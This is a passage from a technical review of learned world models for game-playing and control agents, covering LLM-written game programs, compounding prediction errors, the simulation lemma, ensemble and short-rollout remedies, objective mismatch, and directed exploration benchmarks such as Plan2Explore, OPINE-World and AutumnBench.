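|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker (a small form of poker) | 4.4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto (new) | 6 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of War (new) | 144 | 98.1% | 93.6% |
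| Gin rummy | 500 | 74.6% | 53.8% |

In the harder closed-deck setting, the training games never reveal the hidden cards. The agent can't test whether the program updates hidden states correctly, so it checks only that the histories it invents reproduce the player's observations and that random games run without errors. This resembles PlaNet's training by reconstruction, but the written rules and the required program structure make meaningless hidden states less likely. The share of consistent histories fell to 67% in bargaining and 10% in gin rummy, but stayed above 95% in Leduc poker and Quadranto.

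With open decks, the agent matched or beat Gemini in every hidden-information game except Hand of War, where it won 68 games and lost 118. It lost 50 of those games by making illegal moves. It did better there with closed decks, winning 95 games and losing 67. Lehrach and colleagues suggest the freedom to invent a simpler hidden state may have helped.

The agent failed at gin rummy. With open decks it beat Gemini, but because Gemini forfeited almost every game. Against search with the true rules, the agent forfeited 94% of games. It lost on average even to a player who moved at random, and with closed decks it forfeited at least 97% of its games against that player. Lehrach and colleagues blame the scoring, which has several stages. After a player ends the hand, both players lay out their sets of cards, and the program must count the leftover cards and check for a special penalty. Language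 models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so newer ones may handle such rules better.

### How much is translation?

Lehrach's agent learns a game from written rules as well as recorded play. The rules would state the corridor's six-move limit, which five random games might never show. Gemini needed only two or three calls for the new tic-tac-toe, which suggests that most of that program came from the written rules and that the recorded games served mainly as checks. The experiments always included the rule text, so they can't show how much the agent could have learned from observation alone.

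Björnsson's learner and EMPA had no written rules, but their designers gave them a narrow language suited to the games. WorldCoder used a general language and learned from interaction, but the puzzle it learned was probably in GPT-4's training data. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has neither rule text nor a familiar game to rely on.

### Smaller models

Repeated calls to a large language model are expensive. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to write a game program in one attempt. They first trained it on programs for 23 games, then used reinforcement learning to reward programs that passed automatic tests. They tested it on seven other games.

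The small model's average test score rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024. Programs earn much of this score by meeting basic requirements, such as having the right functions and not crashing. On tests of whether the program followed the game's rules, the small model improved from 8.5% to 14.4%, while GPT-4o scored 33.8%. Both models scored 0% on the rules of gin rummy.

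The small model also struggled to write functions that invent hidden histories. In several programs, it added a comment that the logic was too difficult and substituted a simplified version, such as returning only the last action. Serapio and colleagues did not test how well an agent could play using any of these programs. Their rule tests also relied on example games that were written by a language model and may contain mistakes.

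## How accurate a model must be for planning

Gemini's backgammon program and several of the Sokoban decision trees were more than 99% accurate, yet agents planned badly with them. A single accuracy figure therefore may not show whether a model is good enough for planning.

Four measures are easy to confuse. One-step accuracy is the share of single transitions that a model predicts correctly from real states. Rollout accuracy is how often the model is still right after several steps, when each prediction starts from the previous one. Ranking accuracy is how often the model puts the available moves in the right order. Strength of play is how well the agent does in the real game, which depends on the planner as well as the model.

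The corridor model that always predicts a dark lamp correctly predicts half of single screens and only one in 64 six-move rollouts, yet it ranks all moves correctly. A model that predicts half the true reward also ranks them correctly, although its values are wrong. But a model that is wrong in only one position out of a thousand can cause a loss if that position decides the game.

### How errors compound

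If a model predicts each step correctly with probability *p*, whatever happened before, it gets a whole rollout of *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ:

| One-step accuracy | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 0.5% |

These figures are for whole states. If a model predicts each cell of a 10 by 10 grid with 99.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets the whole grid right only 90.5% of the time. Its chance of completing a 20-step rollout without errors is 13.5%.

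The calculation overestimates the effect of errors that are harmless or soon disappear, such as a wrongly predicted lamp, but underestimates the effect when one error makes the next more likely. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) demonstrated the second problem with Shooter, a game in which the player fires at three targets from a ship at the bottom of the screen. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired, earns 10 for a hit, and earns 10 more if the hit is in line with the target's moving bullseye. The model predicts each pixel from a 7 by 7 patch of the current screen, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving.

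The agent can score without hitting bullseyes, but misplacing even one led to larger errors. The misplaced bullseye produced a screen unlike any in the training data, so the model's next prediction was worse, and after a few steps whole targets disappeared. The model was almost useless for planning, even though it had the lowest one-step error its design allowed.

Talvitie's remedy was to train the model on its own outputs. The program runs the same actions in the game and in the model, then trains the model to predict the game's next state from the model's current state, even if that state is wrong. The model still misplaces bullseyes, but its later predictions return to sensible screens. The agent, which planned with 50 random rollouts of 15 steps, played well with this model but failed with one trained the ordinary way.

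Ordinary training did better than Talvitie's method when the bullseyes stood still and a perfect model was possible. Talvitie's method used a separate model for each step of the rollout. With one model for all steps, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, because training the model to correct a badly wrong screen could teach it that targets appear from nowhere.

Chance events cause another problem. Suppose a game tosses a coin once and leaves it on the table. If the real coin shows heads and the model's shows tails, training penalises the model for correctly predicting that its coin will stay tails.

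### The standard bound

The simulation lemma limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh in 2002. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it as

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

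Here *V* is the policy's value in the game and *V̂* is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest reward error, and ε_T is twice the largest total probability that the model assigns to wrong next states. The transition term grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), because one wrong state can make all later predicted rewards wrong.

Suppose γ is 0.99, and the model predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, so ε_T is 0.02. The bound on the error is then 99, when the highest possible value is 100. If the model misplaces 5%, the bound is 495, far more than any possible error.

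Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a further 1% of the total probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. In fact, only probability that is still in the right place can go astray. At least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains there after *t* steps, which is the same compounding as in the table above. Their corrected bound, rearranged into a single fraction, is

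$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{2(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\big(2(1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\epsilon_T\big)}$$

This gives 49.7 instead of 99, and 83.2 instead of 495. The policy that is best in the model can score lower in the game than the game's best policy by up to twice this error, so the guarantee is still almost useless at 1%.

Lobel and Parr's bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. In that case, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a small chance of falling into a state that gives no reward forever. Model errors do less harm in most games. Many wrong predictions don't affect the score, an agent that replans after every move discards the later part of each rollout, and an error that changes the value of every move by the same amount doesn't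 change their ranking.

The bound uses the model's largest error in any state, while tests usually measure average error, so a good test result doesn't guarantee a small bound. A program with one missing rule can be 99.9% accurate on average and completely wrong wherever that rule applies. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the bound that uses the average error on the training data, but adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. A planner looking for better moves will often depart from that policy, so the penalty will often apply.

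*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the error in value into two parts. Response error comes from predicting the wrong reward in the states that really occur, as when a Sokoban model omits the reward for placing a box. State-displacement error comes from simulating the wrong states, as when a model lets boxes pass through walls, and it is the part that can build up over a rollout.

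### Choosing among flawed rollouts

The simulation lemma compares one policy's value in the model with its value in the game. A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value from many, so it tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose one familiar plan is worth 2 and the model predicts this exactly. All other plans are worth 0, but they lead to unfamiliar states, where the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the planner also considers ten unfamiliar plans, it picks the familiar one 79% of the time. With 100 unfamiliar plans this falls to 10%, and with 1,000 to almost zero. The highest predicted value among the 1,000 averages about 3.2, but that plan is actually worth 0. More search therefore makes the decision worse, though the effect is weaker in practice because similar plans share some of their errors.

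Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, found the same model exploitation in policies for simulated robots that Ha and Schmidhuber saw in Doom. The policies moved towards states with little data, where the model's errors made them look better than they were. The usual protections against overfitting weren't enough, because they ensure accuracy only on states like those in the training data. Stopping early didn't solve the problem either, because the policy's progress was measured with the same model, which made the same mistakes consistently.

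Their remedy was an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. Each simulated step uses a network chosen at random. Once fewer than about 70% of the networks predict that the policy is improving, the agent collects real data again. In the example above, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the standard deviation to 0.45. The planner would then pick the familiar plan over 1,000 others 99.6% of the time.

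The models in real ensembles also share errors. If five corridor models train on games that never reach the sixth move, all five will omit the move limit, and their agreement will look like certainty.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined an ensemble of five networks with the cross-entropy method. Each network predicts a probability distribution to represent randomness in the task, and disagreement between the networks shows where data is lacking. On half-cheetah, where a simulated robot must run, the agent needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a strong model-free algorithm. Kurutach and colleagues report a hundredfold reduction in data compared with model-free methods.

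Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared types of model on cartpole. Networks that predicted a single outcome never reached full performance, even in an ensemble, while those that predicted a distribution did better, alone or combined. On that simple task, at least, representing uncertainty within each network seems to have mattered more than having several networks.

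### Short rollouts from real states

Another remedy is to shorten the rollouts, so errors compound over fewer steps. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start each rollout from a state recorded in real play and simulate only *k* steps. Their agent, MBPO, uses soft actor-critic (SAC) to train a policy on many of these short rollouts. It can learn a 1,000-step task without simulating a whole episode.

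The first theoretical bound in "When to Trust Your Model" gave no reason to use the model at all, because the best rollout length under that bound is zero. Let ε_π measure how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m the model's error on that data. Each extra simulated step gains at most ε_π but loses ε_m + 2ε_π, because the bound assumes that the model gets much worse as the policy changes.

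Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly the model's error really grew, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the error under the new policy, it pays to extend a rollout from *k* to *k* + 1 steps as long as

$$\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$$

With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m′ = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If the model's error were 0.1 or more, the best length would again be zero.

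Short rollouts also worked best in the experiments. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, MBPO did best when rollout length rose from 1 to 15 steps during training, but a fixed length of 1 step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were reasonably accurate but trained a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC still did worse than MBPO when given as many training updates but no simulated data.

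Janner and colleagues also checked directly whether policies exploited errors in the model. On Hopper, a policy's reward in the model closely followed its reward in the real task, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate rewards. Their method, MBPO, also used an ensemble of models, so these results can't be attributed to short rollouts alone.

Dreamer's critic and SAC's learned value estimates both stand in for rewards beyond the end of a short rollout, but an agent that has just started an unfamiliar game has not yet learned reliable estimates. In a long puzzle, rollouts short enough to trust may therefore end before they reach the goal.

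### Accuracy on the wrong things

A model is usually trained to predict everything in its data, while the agent's goal is a high score. Lambert and colleagues named this gap objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, then compared the likelihood each model assigned to test data with the reward a planner earned using that model. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the test data came from expert play, but there was no clear trend when the data covered the whole range of states.

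In one experiment, an evolutionary search adjusted the last layer of a cartpole model, about 1% of the model's weights, to lower the planner's reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a model, but a likelihood test would not detect it.

One way to make a model more useful for planning is to give more weight in training to transitions near an expert's path. This helped an agent learn cartpole from small datasets, but it requires knowing the path beforehand. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the real reward. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the simulation looks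 unrealistic. Value equivalence, the idea behind MuZero, also ties the model's training to the decisions it must support.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a 2025 thesis, argues that the mismatch is often tolerable in a single fixed task, where the model can specialise in states the current policy visits. The mismatch becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

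"Models, Pixels, and Rewards" seems to point the other way. Babaeizadeh and colleagues shrank two image-predicting models to several sizes and let each version learn the control tasks from scratch. For the model that predicts images from earlier images, they compared prediction errors with final scores. A correlation near −1 means that lower error went with higher scores:

| Task | Image error and score | Reward error and score |
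|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | −0.96 | −0.09 |
| Cartpole swing-up | −0.94 | −0.69 |
| Cartpole balance | −0.93 | −0.85 |
| Walker | −0.72 | 0.94 |
| Reacher | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| Finger | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Cup | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Image accuracy was a good guide in four tasks. Reward accuracy was a poor one, and in walker and finger the versions with worse reward predictions scored higher. (All versions did well on cup, so its correlations mean little.)

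Babaeizadeh and colleagues suspect that exploration explains why more accurate models don't always score higher. A model that accurately predicts rewards in familiar states may keep the planner there, while a less accurate one may lead it somewhere better by mistake. When they removed exploration by training all five kinds of model on the same recordings, lower reward error went with higher scores in five of the seven tasks. The models that did best on recordings were often not the ones that did best when learning from scratch.

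These results are compatible with those of Lambert and colleagues. Shrinking a network tends to make all its predictions worse, including those that matter for planning, so overall accuracy falls along with the score. The sabotaged cartpole model was worse only at the predictions that matter for planning. Overall accuracy can therefore help compare large and small versions of one design, but it can't establish that a particular model is reliable enough to plan with.

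### A program that passed every test and lost

Before an agent uses a code world model, the model usually has to reproduce a set of sampled transitions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested whether passing this check is enough for planning.

The game was a small chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, with one added rule. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Games between good players last 100 moves more often. Without the rule, 43% of games between tree-search players lasted that long, compared with 3% of random games.

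GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model, wrote 20 programs from a description that left out the added rule. To pass, a program had to reproduce every transition in about 40 random games. Nine programs passed, all of them tested on samples in which the added rule decided no games. Ten others were tested on samples in which the rule decided at least one game, and all ten failed. The remaining program failed for an unrelated reason.

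An agent that planned with the nine approved programs scored 0.345 against an agent that ran the same search with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. The baseline, in which both agents used the true rules, was 0.499 in the matching games. An agent that planned with programs written from the full description scored 0.471.

The nine programs may have had other faults, so Aguilar Martín measured the effect of the missing rule separately, using a hand-written program that was correct except for that rule. This program would pass the same check whenever the rule was absent from the sample, and a program without the rule was right about at least 98% of the states that its search visited. The agent using the hand-written program scored 0.404 over 2,400 games, compared with a fair baseline of 0.495. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.384 to 0.424 and 0.475 to 0.515, don't overlap. The missing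 rule therefore lowered the score by 0.091.

The expected harm from relying on sampled games is

$$\text{harm} = \text{cost in play} \times (1 - \text{rarity})^N$$

Rarity here is the probability that the rule shows up in one random game, so a smaller number means a rarer rule. *N* is the number of independent games in the check, and the second factor is the probability that none of them reveals the rule. (The earlier figure of 14% for five corridor games without a loss comes from the same calculation.) With a cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%:

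| Games checked | Chance of missing the rule | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60.3% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36.3% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8.0% | 0.007 |

These are averages over many possible checks. An agent whose check missed the rule loses the full 0.091. If a rule shows up in one random game in 1,000, even a check of 100 games would miss it 90% of the time.

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, language models failed to add a rule that appeared in the sample, although the formula assumes they will. GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4 received up to 200 random games at first and new games after each failed attempt, but all 120 resulting programs lacked the rule. Adding 54 real transitions demonstrating the rule did not help. Artificial examples, built from positions that couldn't arise in play, gave worse results, and the larger model's program fell to 0.4% accuracy with them. When the description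 included the rule, GPT-5.4-mini wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

The error reports given to the models in these runs left out the correct outcomes. To test whether this explained the failures, Aguilar Martín included the correct outcomes in the reports, but all 12 new programs still lacked the rule. Nine were about 99.9% accurate and wrong only on the transitions that depended on the rule.

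The incomplete description may have caused some of these failures. In one run, Claude Sonnet noticed the conflicting results but kept the draw because it matched the written rules. An agent with no written rules would avoid that conflict but have a harder task. When GPT models had to write the original chess variant from recorded games alone, none of five attempts passed the check. Aguilar Martín leaves open whether stronger models or coding agents could infer the rule.

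The main result also comes from one game and a rule chosen because it was rare and important. Such rules seem uncommon in simple games. Aguilar Martín tried adding five rules to Connect Four, but none was both rare and important, because random players often reached by chance the situations a planner could force. For tic-tac-toe, a program that passed the sampled check was also correct in all 5,478 reachable states, apart from an irrelevant detail about finished games.

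The second losing example was entirely hand-built. In a hidden-information game called Beacon, random players reach the last round about once in 65,000 games, while competent players always reach it. Aguilar Martín wrote a program that misidentified the opponent's hidden type only in that round. It made no errors in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but lost all 1,200 test games.

The proposed remedy is to test programs on states that a competent player reaches. In Beacon, replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed four errors, enough to reject the program. In the chess variant, the same kind of test showed that the program was missing something, but the language models still couldn't repair it.

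Both tests used a planner that already had the true rules. In an unfamiliar game, an agent can check its predictions only against what happens when it plays. To discover the added chess rule this way, it would have to keep both generals alive for 100 moves and finish with unequal material.

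## Choosing moves that reveal the rules

To find a rule like the one missing from the chess program, an agent has to reach situations where the rule applies, so what it can learn depends on how it chooses its moves.

Random play is enough in the corridor, where about a third of random games last six moves and end in a loss. It fails when a rule takes effect only after a long sequence of specific moves. If a door opens after one exact sequence of ten moves, with four options for each move, a random player opens it about once in a million attempts. PlaNet had this problem on the walker task, where random actions left the robot on the floor.

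An agent that plays for reward leaves different gaps in its model. If it always wins the corridor in two moves, for example, it never learns the move limit. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues measured this effect with Dreamer in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020). They let Dreamer collect data while it learned to make the cheetah robot run forward, then used its world model to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as badly as policies trained in a model trained only on data from random actions.

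### Information gain, novelty and prediction error

An agent that explores deliberately needs a way to score moves before any reward arrives. Novelty measures how rarely the agent has met a situation. Prediction error measures how far the model's prediction was from what happened. Information gain measures how much the agent can expect to learn about the rules:

$$I(o'; w \mid s, a) = H(o' \mid s, a) - H(o' \mid w, s, a)$$

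*o′* is the next observation, and *w* stands for the unknown rules. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The formula takes the agent's current uncertainty about the next observation and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rules.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has made five moves without winning. It gives even odds to a six-move limit, and it is considering a move that won't win:

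| Question | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty with known rules | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the lamp be lit? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Will the game end? | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The loss at the limit and the lamp's blink are equally surprising at first, so prediction error can't distinguish them. After one loss, the agent can predict the limit but still not the lamp. The lamp blinks whatever the player does, so it adds the same error to every move. But if it blinked only after left moves, an agent seeking prediction error could keep moving left and never push the box onto the target.

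Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it appeared soon after Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents in a maze could change the channel on a television. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently. Rewarding novelty instead works for a lamp with only two states, because both become familiar, but a television with endless new pictures always looks novel.

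An early remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops this idea and proves that its reward increases with information gain. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) includes a test that shows why rewarding improvement should help. Half of a 30 by 30 grid displays 200 random black or white pixels, redrawn at every visit. The best possible prediction is grey everywhere, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The error stays that high but stops falling, so the reward for improvement disappears.

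This remedy can also fail with the corridor's move limit. A model that receives only the current screen can't predict when the loss on the sixth move will come. Its error stops falling, and the agent stops exploring a rule that a model with memory could have learned. Even with memory, the agent can observe the limit only by making six moves without a win, which loses the game.

### Plan2Explore

Sekar and colleagues estimate information gain from disagreement between networks. Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses Dreamer's world model and adds five small networks that start from different random weights. Each predicts the encoded features of the next image. The exploration reward is the variance of their predictions μ₁ to μ_K, with mean μ̄:

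$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu\big)^2$$

Say the five networks predict the lamp's brightness as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 before they have much data. The variance of their predictions is 0.10. After many observations they all predict 0.5, so the variance is 0, although each prediction still has a squared error of 0.25. Disagreement therefore fades for random events as well as for rules the agent has learned.

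The agent trains a policy inside its learned model to reach states where the networks' predictions differ. It then uses that policy to play the game, adds the results to its data and repeats the process. Planning ahead matters because the most informative states may be many steps away. The score on cheetah running fell from 784 to 9 in a version that planned only one step beyond recorded states.

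After exploration, Sekar and colleagues supplied a reward function, and the agent trained a policy inside its model without playing again. The table compares models built from 3.5 million steps of different kinds of play. Dreamer received the task's rewards throughout:

| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random play | Dreamer with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 784 | 496 | 0.8 | 889 |
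| Pendulum swing-up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger turn, hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Random play did better than Plan2Explore on all three finger tasks, perhaps because random movements already touch the object often enough. On quadruped walking, a model that covered many kinds of movement was much less useful than one trained on the movements the task required. The tasks contain nothing like a noisy television, so disagreement's lead over prediction error doesn't show how well disagreement resists noise.

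Plan2Explore's 3.5 million steps amount to 3,500 full episodes, far more than an agent usually gets in an unfamiliar game. As in other ensembles, its networks can also agree because they all have the same gap in what they have learned.

### OPINE-World

In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) look for gaps in a program instead. Their agent plays ARC-AGI-3 games and uses a language model to write and repair its code. An extractor turns each screen into a list of objects with types, properties and relations. Other functions predict the next state and the reward, and a planner searches for a sequence of moves that leads to a reward. The agent also keeps notes in English about possible rules that it can't yet write as code.

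As in WorldCoder, the program must reproduce every recorded transition. Once the program passes this replay check, the agent can follow its planner's route to a reward, which also tests the rules the plan relies on. If the game departs from the predictions, the agent abandons the plan and keeps the mismatch as evidence.

The replay check can't detect a rule that the agent has never triggered. To find promising experiments, OPINE-World keeps a table of effects, grouped by object type, action and context, such as which objects are nearby. The games are deterministic, so if a group contains different effects, its description must omit something that affects the outcome.

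Suppose the player has tried to move right ten times, moving six times and staying put four times. OPINE-World measures the uncertainty in these attempts by their entropy, after adding one imaginary observation of each effect so that small samples don't look certain. The entropy is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the attempts by whether there is a wall on the right lowers the average entropy to 0.59. The agent keeps the distinction, treats both cases as mostly understood, and turns to actions it has rarely tried or can't yet explain.

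This approach suits the hidden move limit. If the corridor's screen goes blank after a loss, the table will show that the same move sometimes makes everything vanish, and the language model can search the move history for a cause. The lamp would mislead this approach, because no distinction could explain the blinking. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that random games would need a different treatment.

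They tested the table's contribution on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 4.8. The score takes account of the number of actions used, compared with people:

| Version | Score | Games completed | Score with 400 actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.4 | 20 | 66.0 |
| Without the table | 58.2 | 12 | 53.0 |
| Without the table, exploring a random object 10% of the time | not tested | not tested | 39.5 |

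The model on its own scored 1.5. With GPT-5.5, the full system reached 84.3.

Random exploration made the agent worse, probably because it used up moves and interrupted good plans. Courtis and colleagues attribute the table's benefit to better evidence. In nine games where the full system completed more levels, it discovered 920 distinct effects, compared with 449 without the table. Both versions wrote code for nearly all the effects they saw. But the full system also completed 60 levels, compared with 27, and later levels introduce new objects. The number of effects per completed level was about the same, so some of the extra discoveries resulted from progress rather than causing it. The drop in repeated action sequences, from 14.4% to 6.0%, is stronger evidence that the table affected exploration.

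The table may also help the language model write better code. In one game, Courtis and colleagues gave several versions of the system the same 757 recorded actions, so that differences in exploration could not affect the results. Programs from the full system predicted 83.9% of unseen transitions correctly, compared with 71.6% without the table and 66.9% without the English notes. These gaps are uncertain because each version had five runs and results varied widely between runs.

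Directed exploration can also waste moves. In a game labelled tr87, the agent investigated an uncertainty that had nothing to do with winning. In seven games, removing the table did not meaningfully change which rules the agent tested.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

An agent's game score depends on how well it learns the rules, finds the goal and plans a route to it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a protocol designed to examine the learning more directly. The agent first explores without rewards for as long as it chooses, resetting the game whenever it needs to, and then takes a separate test.

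AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, with three tests for each. In the prediction test, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses the missing part of the last screen from six options. In the change detection test, one rule changes during play and the agent must identify when. In the planning test, the agent must bring part of the grid to a given arrangement and cannot reset.

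The human score was 90.2%, which represents good rather than average performance because Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem. The best of the five models first tested, o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on prediction, 19.8% on change detection and 55.8% on planning. The planning score is less impressive than it looks, since a random player reaches the goal within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time.

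People also reset and waited more than the first five models did. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, compared with less than 7% combined for each of those models. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of their earlier sequence, which makes it easier to see what a single change does. Waiting is useful too, because two of the worlds have hidden states, such as a timer, that change without any action.

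Exploration explains only part of the gap. People triggered 92.5% of the rules in the worlds' programs, and Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5%. Within most models, triggering more rules was associated with somewhat higher scores. But a model can observe a rule's effects without learning the rule, and the models often kept their original explanation when the test contradicted it.

Newer models do much better on a related test. *ExplorationBench* (2026) gives them a manual for an invented programming language, but some of the rules in the manual are false. The models choose and run experiments, then solve 70 new tasks without access to the language. Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0% in its best of three runs and 49.0% in its worst. Choosing the experiments seems to matter, since nine of the ten systems scored lower when they received the experiments from their own best run instead of choosing new ones.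 However, that comparison favours free choice because it uses the best of three runs for chosen experiments and a single run for supplied ones.

### When exploration has a price

WorldTest allows resets, so mistakes do little harm. In ARC-AGI-3, however, every extra action can lower the score, and in Sokoban, a test that pushes a box into a corner may make the level impossible. Information gain doesn't measure this harm or whether what the agent learns will be useful. For example, learning the move limit provides a bit of information but doesn't help an agent that can always win in two moves.

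The value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions. Suppose each level offers a safe win worth 1 point and a longer route worth 2 points, which fails if there is a move limit. The agent gives the limit a probability of 0.7. Testing the long route earns 0.6 points on average, 0.4 less than the safe win. If there is no limit, the agent can gain an extra point on every later level, so the expected gain from the test is 0.3 points per later level. The test is worthwhile if two levels remain afterwards, but not if only one does. The expected information gain is 0.88 bits in both cases.

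If failure ended the whole game, the agent would also lose the safe wins on later levels, and the test would never be worthwhile at these odds. An agent may not know beforehand which mistakes are permanent, because that too depends on the rules.

In principle, Bayesian planning resolves the trade-off between learning the rules and playing to win. The agent assigns a probability to every possible set of rules and treats those probabilities as part of the state. It then searches over its actions, the observations that could follow and how each observation would change the probabilities. An exploratory move gets a high value exactly when the resulting knowledge is expected to improve later play by more than the move gives up now.

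This is feasible for two candidate rules but not for free-form programs. There are about 10^396 strings of 200 printable characters. Most aren't valid programs, but too many are valid to check them all against the recorded play, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish running. The search also grows with the number of moves. With four actions and two possible observations after each, planning 20 moves ahead involves 8^20, or about 10^18, possible histories, each with its own set of probabilities.

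Practical agents therefore rely on approximations. EMPA keeps Bayesian inference manageable with a narrow rule language, but still plans with only its most probable model. Plan2Explore uses five networks in place of all possible rules, and OPINE-World uses one program and a table of effects. None of the three calculates how much a discovery would be worth over the rest of the game.

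## From new levels to new games

An agent that starts every game with no prior knowledge has to use moves to learn that walls block it. A forward model already trained on other games could save those moves, but how much of its learning carries over depends on what is new in the game.

### Three kinds of generalisation

A game can be unfamiliar in its layout, in one of its rules, or in nearly everything. The corridor has a version of each:

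| What is new | Example | A model of the original corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | The corridor is one cell longer, with the target one cell further away | Still right, if it learned the push as a local rule |
| A rule | The player can pull boxes as well as push them | Wrong about one of its six transitions |
| The game | The box symbol now stands for food that vanishes when the player touches it, and the player wins by standing on the target | Wrong about the symbol and about how to win |

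If the player can pull, moving left after pushing the box right brings the box back and restores the start. The old model instead predicts that the player steps back and the box stays where it is. An agent that pushes the box straight to the target would never encounter this error. But in Sokoban, the old model treats a box in a corner as permanently stuck, so a planner using it would give up on levels that the player can still win.

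Researchers also study a milder change, in which only the goal is new. A model that predicts whole states is then still accurate about everything except rewards, but a model like MuZero's may have left out details that the new goal depends on.

Researchers often present evidence for one kind of generalisation as evidence for another. The Neural Game Engine's perfect predictions on huge Sokoban levels show generalisation only to new layouts. PlaNet's single agent for six tasks was trained on all six, so it shows none of the three kinds. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained an agent called ScaleZero on 26 Atari games and took its average score on those same games to confirm its "generalization ability". Training one network to play 26 games is difficult and useful, but the result doesn't show whether the agent can play a game it wasn't trained on.

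### MuZero on new levels and new goals

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, measured two kinds of generalization separately. They tested generalization to new layouts on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with program-generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames, then played levels it had never seen.

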